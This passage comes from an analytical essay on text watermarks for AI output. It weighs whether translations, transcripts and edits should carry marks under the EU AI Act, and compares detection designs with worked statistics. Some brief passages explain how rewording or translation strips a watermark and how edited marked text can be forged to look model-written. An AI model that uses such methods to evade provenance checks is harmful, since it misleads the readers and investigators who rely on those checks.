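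The first two of OpenAI's reasons count against watermarking any text. The concern about stigmatizing non-native speakers is mainly a reason to exempt editing and translation. A non-native speaker who gives ChatGPT only a title and asks for an essay has no better claim to an unmarked text than a native speaker who does the same.

In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie studied watermarking using 1,500 essays from the TOEFL English test and three levels of AI assistance. Xie concludes that watermarks could create "digital accents", with detectors flagging legitimate help for international students as possible AI-generated content. The watermark itself isn't biased toward native English, so any such bias would come from the heavier changes these students tend to request. Xie proposes a statistical correction that would reduce these flags. But heavily polished essays can get scores similar to those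 of generated ones, so a detector that tolerates more polished essays will probably miss more generated ones.

Writers with disabilities could face the same burden. Someone who finds typing painful might dictate rough notes for a report and ask Claude to turn them into full sentences. The result could carry a watermark that a colleague's report, typed unaided, would not. The Commission exempts assistive technology that only transforms what a person has expressed, but Anthropic's policy has no such exception. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, and the concern is mostly about longer documents.

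The law was the main thing that changed between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI's newer watermark still has the weaknesses the company described earlier. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Rijo also reports that rewording or translating the text mostly removes the watermark. OpenAI kept the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". It says its regional approach leaves "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

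Limiting the watermark to the EU can disadvantage people who write English as a second language, the group OpenAI worried about in 2024. Most people in the EU who write English are in that group. If a Portuguese applicant has ChatGPT rework an English cover letter, the letter may be watermarked, while the letter of an American competing for the same job is not. Anthropic would mark both letters. If a provider marks this kind of text, a worldwide policy is fairer to second-language writers.

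### Whether a writer can go elsewhere

Users who object to the watermark can stop using Claude. The Australian magazine Information Age reports that some cancelled their subscriptions over it, including a software engineer who asked why he, as a non-EU citizen, should accept it. For translation, they have alternatives. The Commission does not require marks on faithful translations, so a translation service can leave them out, and a technically skilled writer can run an open model without a watermark.

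This reply holds only if writers know about an invisible mark and are free to switch tools. Many employees have to use whatever their company has approved. Two analysts at the research firm Gartner, quoted in Information Age, expect staff to use unapproved tools to get around transparency measures. An employee who avoids a watermark that way may send confidential documents to a service the company hasn't vetted.

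Users also have less choice with heavy rewrites, because the marking duty covers many of them, whichever company provides the model. When a business builds an app on OpenAI's API, the business decides whether to switch on the watermark, not the person whose text goes through the app.

Writers who object to the watermark have a weaker complaint if they can use another tool, but they still have one. The complaint is weakest for someone who chose Claude knowing about the mark and could easily have used another translator, and strongest for an employee who had no choice of tool and was never told about the mark.

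### What readers want to know

The Next Web quotes Aadit Sheth of The Narrative Company as saying that readers should be able to tell whether the words they read reflect a person's thinking. This is a good reason to mark an essay that a model wrote from a title. But the student's translated essay does reflect her thinking, so Sheth's reason, if anything, supports leaving it unmarked.

A better argument for marking translations is that the reader depends on the model's words and suffers from its mistakes. *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation*, a guide from Lara Translate, which sells machine translation, warns that models can add, drop or change meaning. Such errors can alter a contract or misdescribe a product. The risk is real, though the company cites it to promote its specialised model over general ones such as Claude. A tenant who signs a translated lease has good reason to ask whether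 a competent person checked the translation.

A hidden watermark would not help the tenant much. She cannot access the detector, and a positive result would not show whether a bilingual lawyer had reviewed the text. The lawyer might have corrected the only dangerous clause and left the rest of the watermark intact. A visible note such as "machine translation, not reviewed" would be more useful, and she could read it without special software.

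Readers cannot always count on writers to disclose their use of AI. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) cites research by Draxler and others showing that people are less likely to acknowledge help from AI than from another person. It also cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by the organisation Trusting News, in which about 94% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI.

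That survey figure does not show which uses people care about. Fang and colleagues asked 727 adults in the United States about this. Each participant read one short scenario, from a reader's or a writer's point of view, and answered yes or no when asked if disclosure was necessary. The scenarios varied in how firmly the writer steered the AI, how directly they used its output, how much effort they made, and whether they could have produced something similar alone.

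Overall, writers saw less need for disclosure than readers did. The paper reports that writers' odds of calling it necessary were 80% lower, but the statistical model includes interactions between point of view and the other factors, so that figure applies only when the writer gives the AI little direction and the other three factors are also low. If the writer directs the AI firmly, the interaction term of 1.547 shrinks the gap in log odds from −1.593 to −0.046, which makes writers' odds only about 4% lower.

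Readers' odds of wanting disclosure were 71% lower when the user firmly steered the model, and about 2.6 times as high when the user used the output directly. A student who has a model translate her finished essay and uses the result directly does both, and her steering is about as firm as possible. The scenarios shown to readers described general features of AI use rather than tasks such as translation, so applying the results to her takes some guesswork. Readers would probably see less need for disclosure in her case than for an essay where the model took the lead.

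One result supports the complaint about unequal burdens. Readers' odds of wanting disclosure were about 2.1 times as high when the writer could not have produced similar work without AI. Suppose two students submit equally good machine translations, but only one of them could have written the English without AI. On these figures, readers would be more likely to want disclosure from the student who needed the help.

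### Translators and translation companies

Publishers usually credit a book's translator but rarely its proofreader, because the translator's choices affect nearly every sentence. Human translators therefore have their own claim to recognition, which unmarked machine translation could undermine. A publisher is also cheated if it hires a translator for a novel and receives Claude's translation with a few changes, even though the original author wrote every scene.

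In this case a watermark would provide strong evidence. Even if the model's translations are so predictable that two draws give the same word 95% of the time (c = 0.95), an 80,000-word novel has an expected z of about 7 in the one-round calculation. If the translator changes one word in ten at random, z is still about 4.2. Exempting translations would deprive a trade that machine translation directly threatens of this evidence. The positions of literary translators' associations on text watermarks are harder to establish than those of the companies that sell machine translation.

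Lara Translate considers the exemption for translations strong in general but not absolute. For sensitive or published material, it advises companies to have a competent person review the translation and to record who took responsibility. Like other sellers of machine translation, it benefits if its customers' documents don't carry an AI mark. Its advice is still sound, because a reviewer can correct errors such as a mistranslated dosage, which a watermark can't do.

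### Keeping machine text out of training data

The developer Donn Felker, quoted by The Next Web, said watermarks can help companies avoid training models on their own output, which he called a "snake eating itself". This use of watermarks does not involve judging writers.

Google researchers worked on this problem long before chatbots became popular. Translation systems learned from pairs of web pages with the same content in two languages. If a website had used Google Translate for its Hindi pages, the next version of the system could learn the previous version's mistakes. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues (2011), in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction*, estimated how common this was by searching the source code of such pages for translation plug-ins. Pages with a plug-in supplied 50.6% of the material pairing Tagalog with English, 44.5% for Hindi and 41.9% for Galician.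 The search would have missed translations pasted in by hand.

Their watermark worked by choosing between whole sentences. For each source sentence, the system produced 100 candidate translations, and a secret hash function turned each one into a random-looking series of 0s and 1s. The software favoured candidates with unusually many 1s but penalised those the translation model rated worse. To check a document, the researchers applied the hash function to all its sentences and counted the 1s, which should make up about half the digits in an unmarked document. They classified the document as watermarked if chance would produce such a high count less than 5% of the time.

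Changing one word in a sentence would give it completely different bits, so the researchers tried a second version that hashed overlapping sequences of three to five words. An edit then affected only the sequences containing the changed word. Hashing single words would have been even more robust to edits, but common words recur so often that their bits distort the count, and far too many unmarked documents tested positive.

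They tested both versions on translations from English into Arabic, French, Hindi and Turkish, allowing a quality loss of 0.2 BLEU points. In French, the whole-sentence version detected 85% of the watermarked text, measured in words, and the short-sequence version 77%. The whole-sentence version detected more than 90% in each of the other languages. False positive rates ranged from 1.8% to 7.5%, depending on the language and version.

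Such error rates are acceptable for filtering data. If about half of a Tagalog collection is machine-translated, a filter that catches 85% of it and wrongly removes 5% of the human text would reduce the machine-translated share to about 14%. Losing 5% of the human text is a small loss for a dataset, but a university that falsely accused 5% of its honest students would cause a scandal.

Fernandez and colleagues found the same problem with common word sequences, which can make unmarked text score too high or too low. They tried 50 secret keys for each setup and kept the one whose scores on unmarked text came closest to chance. They then checked the false positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A careful provider can make a detector far stricter than the 2011 filter.

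Researchers have also found that watermarks can be "radioactive", meaning that a model trained on watermarked text picks up detectable traces of the pattern. Fernandez and colleagues describe using this effect to find out whether a model has trained on copyrighted documents or benchmark questions. In principle, a provider could use it to check whether a competitor had trained on its model's output. Watermarking users' translations might therefore serve the provider's commercial interests as well as the quality of future models.

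The main limitation is that each company's key can detect only that company's text. That was enough for Google, which wanted to filter out its own translations, but the web now contains text from many companies' models. Companies would need access to each other's detectors to filter more thoroughly.

### What each purpose requires

Whether to watermark a task's output depends on the watermark's purpose. The table gives a judgement for each of four purposes, assuming the person asked only for the task named.

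| Purpose | Proofreading | Transcription | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing readers | No | No, but an unchecked transcript needs a visible note | A visible note is better than a watermark |
| Academic integrity | No | No | Only where the course assesses the language itself |
| Investigating fraud | Little practical use | No | Yes |
| Filtering training data | No | No | Yes |

A reader gains nothing from knowing that software corrected the commas in an article. But automatic transcripts and translations can contain serious errors, so readers would benefit from a visible note on what the software did and whether anyone checked the result.

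Most courses allow students to correct their spelling, and dictating an essay may be a disabled student's only practical way to write one. Marks on either would make honest work look suspicious. The case for marking translations depends on the course. A history teacher mainly assesses the argument, and marks on translated essays would make it harder to pick out the essays that a model wrote. A teacher of English composition has a legitimate reason to want translations marked, but having students write in class seems a better solution than marking every translation for the benefit of language courses.

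Fraud investigators have the best case for a broad mark. A scammer can write one message and have a model translate it into twenty languages, so the translations are part of the fraud even though a person wrote the original. A watermark would show which company might have relevant records, though it would not name the scammer. In the one-round calculation, with c at 0.8, a single 100-word message has an expected z of about 1. Fifty messages of that length, tested together, would reach about 7 if they were worded differently, since repeated phrases add little evidence. If the model only polished the scammer's own English, it would rarely change enough for the watermark to be detected, even in a large batch. The scammer could also avoid the watermark by using an unmarked model.

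Investigators are better off if genuine transcripts are unmarked. If accurate transcripts carry almost no watermark, a strong watermark in a supposed transcript of a phone call is a reason to suspect that a model made up the conversation. Deliberately adding a watermark to genuine transcripts would remove that clue.

For training data, the source of the wording matters more than the source of the ideas. A proofread essay or an accurate transcript is still human language, and a company would want to keep it in its training data. A machine translation can pass on the translating model's errors and habits to a model trained on it, even if a person supplied every idea. Google's researchers set out to solve this problem.

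The four purposes therefore conflict mainly over translation. Marking translations helps with investigating fraud and filtering data, but most teachers would be better off without the mark. Filtering, though, works even if only the company has a detector. Venugopal and colleagues kept the hash function and the rule for choosing sentences secret, so Google could recognise its own translations without giving teachers or employers a way to do the same.

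## Ways to make the mark depend on the task

The purposes of watermarking conflict mainly over translation, so a provider might want to leave translations unmarked, or mark them differently, while still marking new text. Deciding which answers to mark is much harder than turning the watermark on or off, which is easy. Google's developer documentation describes SynthID Text as a step that adjusts the model's word probabilities during generation, so a provider can include or skip it for each answer without retraining the model.

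A request that combines two tasks is a good test of any design. Suppose the student uploads a 2,000-word report in Portuguese and asks the model to "translate my report and add a conclusion". The model returns the translation and a 300-word conclusion. The Commission's guidelines exempt a faithful translation but not a new conclusion. A 100-word conclusion might not need a mark either, because, according to the United Nations University article, the Code of Practice excludes texts of fewer than 200 tokens.

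In the one-round calculation, with c at 0.8 for the translation and 0.5 for the conclusion, the expected z is 4.5 for the translation alone, 4.3 for the conclusion alone and 5.7 for the two together. The threshold is 3.09, so a detector would usually find a watermark in either part.

### Marking everything and reporting more

Uniform marking puts the watermark on every answer, so only the detector's report can reflect the task. Anthropic says only that a mark indicates that content "may have been generated or processed by Claude". That is true of the student's document, but her teacher cannot tell from it which part Claude translated and which it wrote.

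A detector could also report an estimate of how much of a text carries the watermark. The simplest method divides the average excess score per word by the excess that fully watermarked text would have. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) develops estimators for this problem and tests them on open models.

Any such estimate depends on how freely the model could choose its words. In the one-round calculation, fully watermarked open-ended prose has an excess of 0.125 per word, and the student's document averages 0.06. A detector calibrated for open-ended prose would estimate that the watermark covers 48% of the document, although the model chose every word.

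Even with the right assumption about c, the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 1/z, where z is the score the text would have if fully watermarked. For a 2,000-word translation, this is 22 percentage points, so an estimate of 60% is compatible with anything from about a fifth of the words to all of them. For open-ended prose of the same length, the standard error is 9 points. More rounds would reduce both errors.

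Later editing also distorts the estimate, since changing 10% of the tokens can spoil up to half of SynthID-Text's scores. Edits concentrated in one passage spoil fewer scores than edits scattered throughout, because they leave longer stretches intact. The estimate therefore measures how much of the watermark has survived, which can be much less than the share of the text that the model wrote.

Other methods try to find where the watermark is. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) looks for whole marked passages, while *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) provides theoretical guarantees for finding marked tokens, even when human edits have left only a small fraction of the watermark. Single words are hard to classify. With one round, if half the words in a text are marked, the best guess about one word is right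 56% of the time for open-ended prose and 52.5% for a translation. Passages are easier to classify because they combine evidence from many words, which is why the method by He and colleagues works best on long ones.

A detector that scores each passage separately might distinguish the conclusion of the student's document from the translation. The conclusion's average score per word would be about 2.4 standard errors higher, if the teacher already knew where the conclusion began. If the detector had to search for the boundary, it would fairly often find differences that large by chance. Even a clear difference would show only that the model had more freedom in the last 300 words, which could also happen if it were loosely translating an informal passage.

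### A switch in the product

A provider could also apply the watermark by product, marking text from its chat window but not from a dedicated translation service. The translation service would accept only a document and a target language, so the provider would not have to infer the task from a user's instructions.

OpenAI's API already lets developers turn the watermark on or off for any task. Rijo quotes OpenAI as saying that this lets customers "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". A company with one app for translating manuals and another for writing advertisements could turn the watermark on only for the advertisements. It could also leave both unmarked and look for another way to comply with the law.

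One sensible argument for leaving the choice to developers is that a developer knows what its app is for, while OpenAI sees only the requests. A study for the European Commission also gives some support to varying the marking by product. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) recommends watermarks and metadata for general-purpose text generation, mainly watermarks for assistants built into a particular product, and metadata for sensitive documents such as medical reports. These are an independent expert's views, and translation is not one of the categories.

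Switching the watermark on or off by product works poorly for chatbots, which handle many kinds of task. Many people translate in the same window where they ask for essays, and exempting a separate translation service would not help them unless they knew about it. That service would also still use a language model, which might condense the source text or follow an instruction inside it instead of only translating it.

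For the mixed request, the student would have to use the translation service first and then ask the chatbot for a conclusion. Only the conclusion would be marked, as the guidelines require. But once she combines the two parts, the 2,000 unmarked words weaken the evidence of a watermark. The whole document has an expected z of 1.6, and a detector that scored it as a single text would flag about 6% of such documents.

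The detector could instead check eight passages of about 300 words each. To keep the false positive rate for the whole document at one in 1,000, the threshold for each passage would have to rise from 3.09 to about 3.7. If one of the passages lined up with the conclusion, the detector would still find it about three times in four. Any provider that stops marking translations should therefore offer a detector that scores passages, or it will lose much of its ability to find new text added to translations.

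### A classifier that reads the request

In a general chatbot, a small model could read each request, along with any attached text and earlier messages, before the main model starts to write. It would return a label such as "transformation" or "generation", which would turn the watermark off or on. Chatterji and colleagues used similar classifiers on ChatGPT messages, so this kind of labelling is clearly possible at scale. However, a wrong label matters less in statistics than when it decides whether a particular student's work is watermarked.

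The classifier would not have to be very accurate to help. In the department with 1,000 essays, uniform marking meant that 33% of the flagged essays were AI-drafted, compared with 99% under a perfect exemption for transformed text. If a classifier mislabelled 5% of each kind of request, the share would be 90%. At 20%, it would be 66%, still twice the share under uniform marking. These figures assume that users describe their tasks honestly and that the law exempts all the transformed essays.

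The classifier has to decide whether to watermark an answer before any of it exists, because the watermark is added as the model writes. This works for "correct the spelling" but not for "make this sound professional", which might lead the model to change a dozen words or nearly all of them. The software could run the classifier again after each paragraph, but it could not remove the watermark from paragraphs the user had already seen.

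It can also misclassify a message taken out of context. Suppose the student has the model write an essay in Portuguese, then types "now put it into English". On its own, the last message is a translation request. A classifier given the whole conversation can detect that the model wrote the original, but it can't if she pastes the essay into a new chat.

The extra privacy risk is small if the provider discards the label once the answer is finished, because the provider already has to process the request to answer it. If the provider stores the labels, it builds up a record of which customers use the model to write and which use it to translate.

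A classifier that gives each request one label will mislabel part of the student's mixed request. If the label is "generation", the whole document gets the watermark, and if it is "transformation", the conclusion goes unmarked, which the guidelines do not allow. The provider could instead have the main model signal where the translation ends and the new text begins, so that the software can switch the watermark on at that point. This would give the same result as two separate requests without making the student change tools, but the provider would depend on the model to label its own output correctly.

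### Comparing the answer with the user's text

Software could measure how much of the answer was already in the user's text, regardless of how the request was worded. As in tools that compare two versions of a document, words that appear in the same order in both texts would count as copied, and the rest would count as new. The watermark would apply only to new passages longer than, say, 20 words.

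Under that rule, eight corrections in an 800-word essay would carry no watermark. This is a small gain, since a watermark in so few words would almost never have been detectable. The rule would matter more for the press release with 100 replaced words, which might otherwise carry a detectable watermark. If the model added a new paragraph to the release, that paragraph would still be marked.

To apply the rule during generation, the software could check whether the last few words of the answer also appear in the user's text. It would leave the watermark off while the answer matched that text and turn it on once a new passage ran past 20 words. Alternatively, the provider could generate an unmarked answer, compare it with the user's text, and have a model rephrase the new passages with a watermark, much as Fernandez and colleagues did with existing books. This requires a second round of generation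 and may change wording that was already good.

The rule fails for translation. "A maioria dos leitores achou o argumento convincente" becomes "most readers found the argument convincing", which shares no words with the original. The software would treat everything in the translation except names, numbers and quotations as new text, so on the student's mixed request it would have the same result as uniform marking.

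To recognise a translation, the software would need to compare meanings. Language technology usually does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Each list defines a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings have a small angle between them. *SimKey* (Kodama, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings for a different purpose, to help a watermark survive rewording. It bases the key at each step on the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact words.

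Their method asks several random yes-or-no questions about the direction of the embedding and turns the answers into a key. If two texts are separated by an angle of θ degrees, the chance that they give the same answers to b questions is

(1 − θ/180)^b.

The researchers used four questions. With that number, two texts 20 degrees apart produce the same key 62% of the time, and two texts 60 degrees apart do so only 20% of the time. When the researchers translated watermarked English text into French and back, the watermark was easier to detect than one made with ordinary keys. This suggests that embeddings can match texts by meaning after the wording has changed, but both of the texts compared were in English. An exemption for translation would need embeddings that work across languages, including languages with relatively little training data.

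The software would also have to match up sentences, because a translator may split one sentence or join two. It should check the match in both directions. If every sentence of the answer has a source but half the source sentences have no counterpart, the answer is probably a summary, which the guidelines require providers to mark. Finally, someone would have to choose how similar two sentences must be to count as a match. "The drug is safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close even though their meanings are opposite.

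In the mixed request, many sentences in the conclusion will resemble sentences the student wrote, because a good conclusion restates the report's findings. Software that only looked for a similar source sentence might exempt the conclusion as well. One remedy is to let each source sentence account for only one sentence or short passage of the answer, so that none would be left to match the conclusion after the translation had used them all.

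Comparing meanings would also exempt faithful paraphrases, whose status under the guidelines is unclear. A provider that wanted to mark them could also compare the wording, since a paraphrase uses different words in the same language as the original. It would then have to decide how many changed words turn polishing into rewriting, which the Commission has not decided.

### A key or code for each task

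If a provider turns the watermark off for translations, fraud investigators and people who filter training data lose useful evidence. The provider could instead keep it on and use different secret keys for each task, such as generating, translating or editing text. According to Google's documentation, developers define a list of keys for each watermarking configuration, so three configurations would be enough for these tasks. The detector would score a text with all three sets of keys and report which set matched.

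The provider still has to choose a key for each answer, based on the product, a classifier or a comparison of texts. But a mistake gives the text the wrong label, which is better than leaving it without a watermark, as an on-off switch could. If a classifier labels a new essay as a translation, an investigator can still tell that the provider's model produced the text.

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version of this technique, called Cycle-Shift. It treats every possible message as a separate key, and the detector tries them all. This is practical for a few labels, but the work doubles with each extra bit. For a 32-bit message, which is long enough to identify individual users, the detector would have to try more than four billion keys.

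Each additional key also gives unmarked text another chance to match by luck. Keeping the overall false positive rate at one in 1,000 therefore requires a higher threshold, and a text must be longer to reach it. The table gives the length at which the expected z meets the threshold in the one-round calculation.

| Possible labels | Threshold z for each key | Words of open-ended prose | Words of translation |
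|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain watermark) | 3.09 | 150 | 950 |
| 3 (generated, translated, edited) | 3.40 | 185 | 1,160 |
| 256 (8 bits) | 4.47 | 320 | 2,000 |
| 65,536 (16 bits) | 5.54 | 490 | 3,070 |

Three labels therefore require about a fifth more text, which is a modest increase. The "edited" label would rarely be useful, though, because light edits leave too little watermark for any key to match.

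Research on longer codes, known as multi-bit watermarks, mostly addresses the harder problem of embedding a user's identity or a timestamp. Many of these methods assign each token to one bit of the message, and the token counts as a vote for 0 or 1. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts each token as a vote on several bits at once. It also uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the detector can recover the message when some votes are wrong.

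The researchers tested WeaveMark on news-like text from LLaMA-3-8B, counting a message as recovered only if every bit was right. In 200-token passages, WeaveMark recovered 96.6% of 16-bit messages, while three earlier methods recovered between 60.5% and 83.5%. For 32-bit messages, it recovered 89.8%, compared with 20.8% for BiMark, an earlier method that also leaves average word probabilities unchanged. After the researchers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, recovery of 16-bit messages fell to 86% for WeaveMark and 30.7% for BiMark.

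A task label needs only two bits, so these results are encouraging. But news-like text gives a model much more freedom than a translation does. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes*, give a formula that shows the effect. Their method writes every token as a string of 0s and 1s and tries to make each digit match an intended value. If the model gives a probability of q to a 1, the digit matches with a probability of

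1 − |1/2 − q|.

The match is certain when the two digits are equally likely. It falls to 60% when one digit has a 90% probability, and to 50%, no better than chance, when only one digit is possible. Redundancy can correct occasional mismatches, but it can't recover information from places where only one word was possible. In the one-round calculation, a translation with c at 0.8 needs about six times as many words as open-ended prose to give the same evidence. A code that takes 200 tokens to recover from a news story might take well over 1,000 in a translation.

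A code can also make it harder to tell whether a text has a watermark at all. Park and colleagues explain that the detector isn't given the message in advance, so it usually takes the value with the most votes for each bit and measures how strong that majority is. Even random text produces some majority. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times and counts whichever side came up more often, the average count is about 54, not 50. The detector needs a higher threshold to allow for this. WeaveMark avoids the problem by reserving some rounds for a plain watermark that doesn't depend on the message, which leaves fewer rounds for the code.

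Gloaguen and colleagues criticise most earlier studies for testing recovery only on texts already known to be watermarked. A university would mostly check texts with no watermark, and a decoder that always returns its best guess would give every one of them a task label. Their own method tests each bit separately for statistical significance. A detector built this way could report a watermark without naming the task when the text gives too little evidence to identify it, as a short translation often would.

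The main privacy concern is what else a code might contain. *SimpleMark* (2026) lists a user identifier, a timestamp and a "policy tag" as possible messages. A task label would be a kind of policy tag. Anthropic can currently say that nothing in its watermark identifies a user. If it added a code, users could not read it without the key, so they would have to trust that it held only the task. There is also a technical reason to keep the label short. According to the paper, a longer message generally requires a stronger change to the model's word choices.

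For the student's mixed request, the software would need to switch from the "translated" key to the "generated" key at the start of the conclusion. If the detector scored the whole document at once, the expected z would be 4.2 for the "translated" key and 1.6 for the "generated" key. With a threshold of 3.4, it would report "translated" 78% of the time and "generated" 3% of the time. This could mislead the teacher more than a plain watermark would, because she would seem to have proof that the model had only translated. Checking eight passages with each of three keys would detect the generated conclusion about two times in three, again assuming that one of the passages lined up with it.

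### A signed record of what the model did

Metadata can describe the task. C2PA, the open standard behind Content Credentials, defines actions for a signed record called a manifest. They include `c2pa.created`, `c2pa.edited`, `c2pa.converted` for a change of format and `c2pa.translated` for a change of language. The provider's software would choose the action, sign the manifest and attach it to the file. Anyone with a C2PA reader could then see the recorded action without needing a secret key.

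OpenAI's checker for images already bases its result on the recorded action. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, the checker reports AI-generation credentials as "detected" only if a valid manifest names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation action. If a valid manifest lacks such an action, the result is "not detected", though the checker can still show who issued it. The same approach would suit a translated document. The checker would not call it AI-generated, but a reader could still see that a model had translated it.

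Anthropic's public checker is less specific than the standard allows. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* says that a credential shows Claude "may have made or processed the file" but doesn't show who authored the content. The result would be more informative if Anthropic recorded the task and the checker displayed it.

The manifest can easily record the student's mixed request by listing a translation and the creation of new text, and it could note which part of the document each applies to. No other design describes both parts as exactly, and the length of the conclusion makes no difference.

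However, the manifest doesn't carry over if she copies the text into an email or a university's submission form. It is also tied to the exact content that was signed, so if she corrects a typo in a program that doesn't support C2PA, a checker will find that the file no longer matches the manifest.

Puccetti describes a trade-off between marks that are hard to forge and marks that are hard to remove. A signed record is very hard to forge but easy to remove. A watermark survives moderate editing, so someone can insert harmful statements into marked text and make them appear to come from the provider's model. Using both does not fully solve this problem, because an attacker can delete the signed record and then edit the watermarked text.

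The loss of metadata matters less when the person holding the file wants to keep the metadata. A student accused of having AI write her essay could send her teacher the file Claude gave her, with a signed record that Claude had translated the essay. Someone who had Claude write the whole essay would have no reason to keep the record, but deleting it wouldn't remove the watermark. Combining a uniform watermark with a task-specific credential could protect honest users while still watermarking translations. The student would still bear the burden of proof, and the credential would help her only if Claude had delivered the translation as a file that could carry one.

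Puccetti also discusses logging, in which the provider records its outputs to check against later. He expects schools to make more use of closed AI systems whose logs tutors can read. A log would show the student's whole request and the model's answer, which is much better evidence of authorship than any mark. It would also let her teacher read everything she had asked, including questions unrelated to cheating.

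### Why a supplier may prefer to mark everything

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models to thousands of other companies, which makes marking text at the model level attractive. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* warns that a company that builds a product on someone else's model can itself have a duty to mark the output, and that most companies take on this duty without noticing. A small software firm is unlikely to develop its own watermark, so it will want to rely on the model's.

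Suppliers use this as a selling point. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a guidance page for customers, describes its provenance signals for images and audio as easy to carry forward "without additional investment from customers". For text, OpenAI expects API customers to turn on the watermark themselves, so those who don't know about the setting don't get this benefit.

The supplier also knows less about the task than the firm that built the product. A legal app might split a contract into 200 clauses and send each one to Claude with the instruction "render this in clear English". That could mean translating a Polish contract or rewriting an English one for tenants. The firm knows which, but Anthropic would have to guess from fragments. Even if it guessed right, the app might combine the answers with other text before a reader saw them.

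A similar uncertainty applies to geography. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher who writes about language models, asked why Anthropic did not limit its watermark to users in the EU, since the watermark requires no retraining. Someone replied that a provider cannot know where its output will end up when it generates text, so the only reliable way to comply is to mark all of it. This is a good argument for marking text that the law covers, wherever the customer is, but it does not justify marking a faithful translation, which is exempt even for readers in the EU.

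A classifier or comparison tool would have to run on every cloud platform that offers Claude and give the same answer on each, or two customers with identical requests would get different marks. The watermark works on all of these platforms because Anthropic applies it in the model, but file credentials are available only where a platform supports Claude's file features.

A supplier could handle most of these problems by leaving the watermark on by default and letting business customers request a different key for products that only translate or transcribe. The firm that knows the task would make the choice, and the default would still cover firms unaware of Article 50. For its own chat app, the supplier would need a classifier to identify the task. Switching keys is also safer there than turning the watermark off, because the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

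The table compares the six designs. Its ratings are judgements, because no provider has published a test of task-dependent marking for text.

| Design | Accuracy | Privacy | Cost | Openness to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform marking with a more detailed detector report | Finds long translations and new text, but cannot reliably tell them apart | Requires no record of the task | Low | Hard for users to exploit, but readers can misinterpret a result |
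| Switch by product or API setting | High for a tool with one task, poor for a chatbot | Requires only the choice of tool | Low | Moderate, since a developer can choose the wrong setting |
| Classifier that reads the request | Probably good for clear requests, poor for vague or mixed ones | Good unless the provider stores the labels | Moderate, with an extra check on every request | High, since users can misdescribe a task |
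| Comparison with the user's text | Good for editing; fails for translation unless it compares meanings | Uses only text already in the conversation | Low for words, higher for meanings | High, since users can paste in text that another model wrote |
| Separate key or code for each task | Depends on what chooses the key; three labels need about a fifth more text | Weaker, since a code could also hold a user's identity | Moderate, with several keys to check | Moderate, since a false label still leaves a watermark |
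| Signed record of the action | Depends on what chooses the action; can describe mixed tasks, but copying the text loses the record | Shows the task to anyone who has the file | Moderate, and requires compatible files and software | Easy to remove but hard to forge |

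## What an exemption does to incentives

A provider that leaves translations unmarked has to rely on the user's account of where the original came from. Someone can have a model write an essay, present it as their own and ask for a translation, which will have no watermark. The provider sees only the text and the request, so it can't distinguish this person from an honest student. How much this matters depends on how many of these people could easily have got unmarked text anyway, and on how much broader watermarking would harm honest writers.

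### The cost in missed cases

In the department with 1,000 essays, a model drafted 100 and translated or reworked another 300 that students had written themselves. Suppose 40 of the 100 students with AI-drafted essays misuse the exemption. The detector still flags 90% of the other 60, so it catches 54 AI-drafted essays instead of 90.

| What the provider marks | AI-drafted essays flagged | Students' own essays flagged | AI-drafted share of the flagged essays |
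|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90 | 181 | 33% |
| Only new text, no misuse | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| Only new text, 40 misuse the exemption | 54 | 1 | 98% |
| New text and heavy rewrites, no misuse | 90 | 91 | 50% |
| New text and heavy rewrites, 40 misuse the exemption | 54 | 91 | 37% |

If 40 students misuse a full exemption, 36 more AI-drafted essays go unflagged than under uniform marking, but 180 fewer students are wrongly suspected, or five for each additional missed essay. A flag is still about 98% reliable. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence than before that an essay wasn't AI-drafted, because the AI-drafted share of unflagged essays rises from 1.4% to 4.9%.

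The tradeoff is worse if the provider still marks heavy rewrites, as the Commission's guidelines require. If half of the 300 essays are heavy rewrites, misuse still means 36 fewer catches, but the exemption spares only 90 students. A flag is then correct 37% of the time, hardly better than under uniform marking. A provider that follows the guidelines closely would benefit much less from its exemption than one would expect from the 98% figure.

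A fraud investigator might still prefer to have the 36 extra catches. They are less useful to a university than they seem, because two thirds of the flags under uniform marking fall on students' own work. A teacher therefore can't act on a flag without other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation with the student, and that evidence might have exposed some of the 36 without a watermark.

The 98% also assumes a false positive rate of 0.1%, which may be too low. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that detectors often exceed the false positive rate they are set to. One reason is that the usual guarantee is an average over all possible secret keys, while a provider uses only one. If 90% of keys never flagged human text and the other 10% flagged 10% of it, the average would be 1%, but a provider using one of the latter keys would wrongly flag 10% of human text.

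Another reason is that providers may set the threshold using a sample of unmarked text, and that threshold can produce too many false positives on other kinds of text. Dao and colleagues tested SynthID with a threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, and every key they tried exceeded that rate on Python code. This doesn't show that Claude's detector fails on essays, because essays are not code and the exact detectors that Anthropic and Google use are not public. But in the example with 40 misusers and a full exemption, a false positive rate of 1% on the texts people check would lower the reliability of a flag from 98% to about 86%, and a rate of 5% would lower it to about 55%.

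### How much an exemption adds

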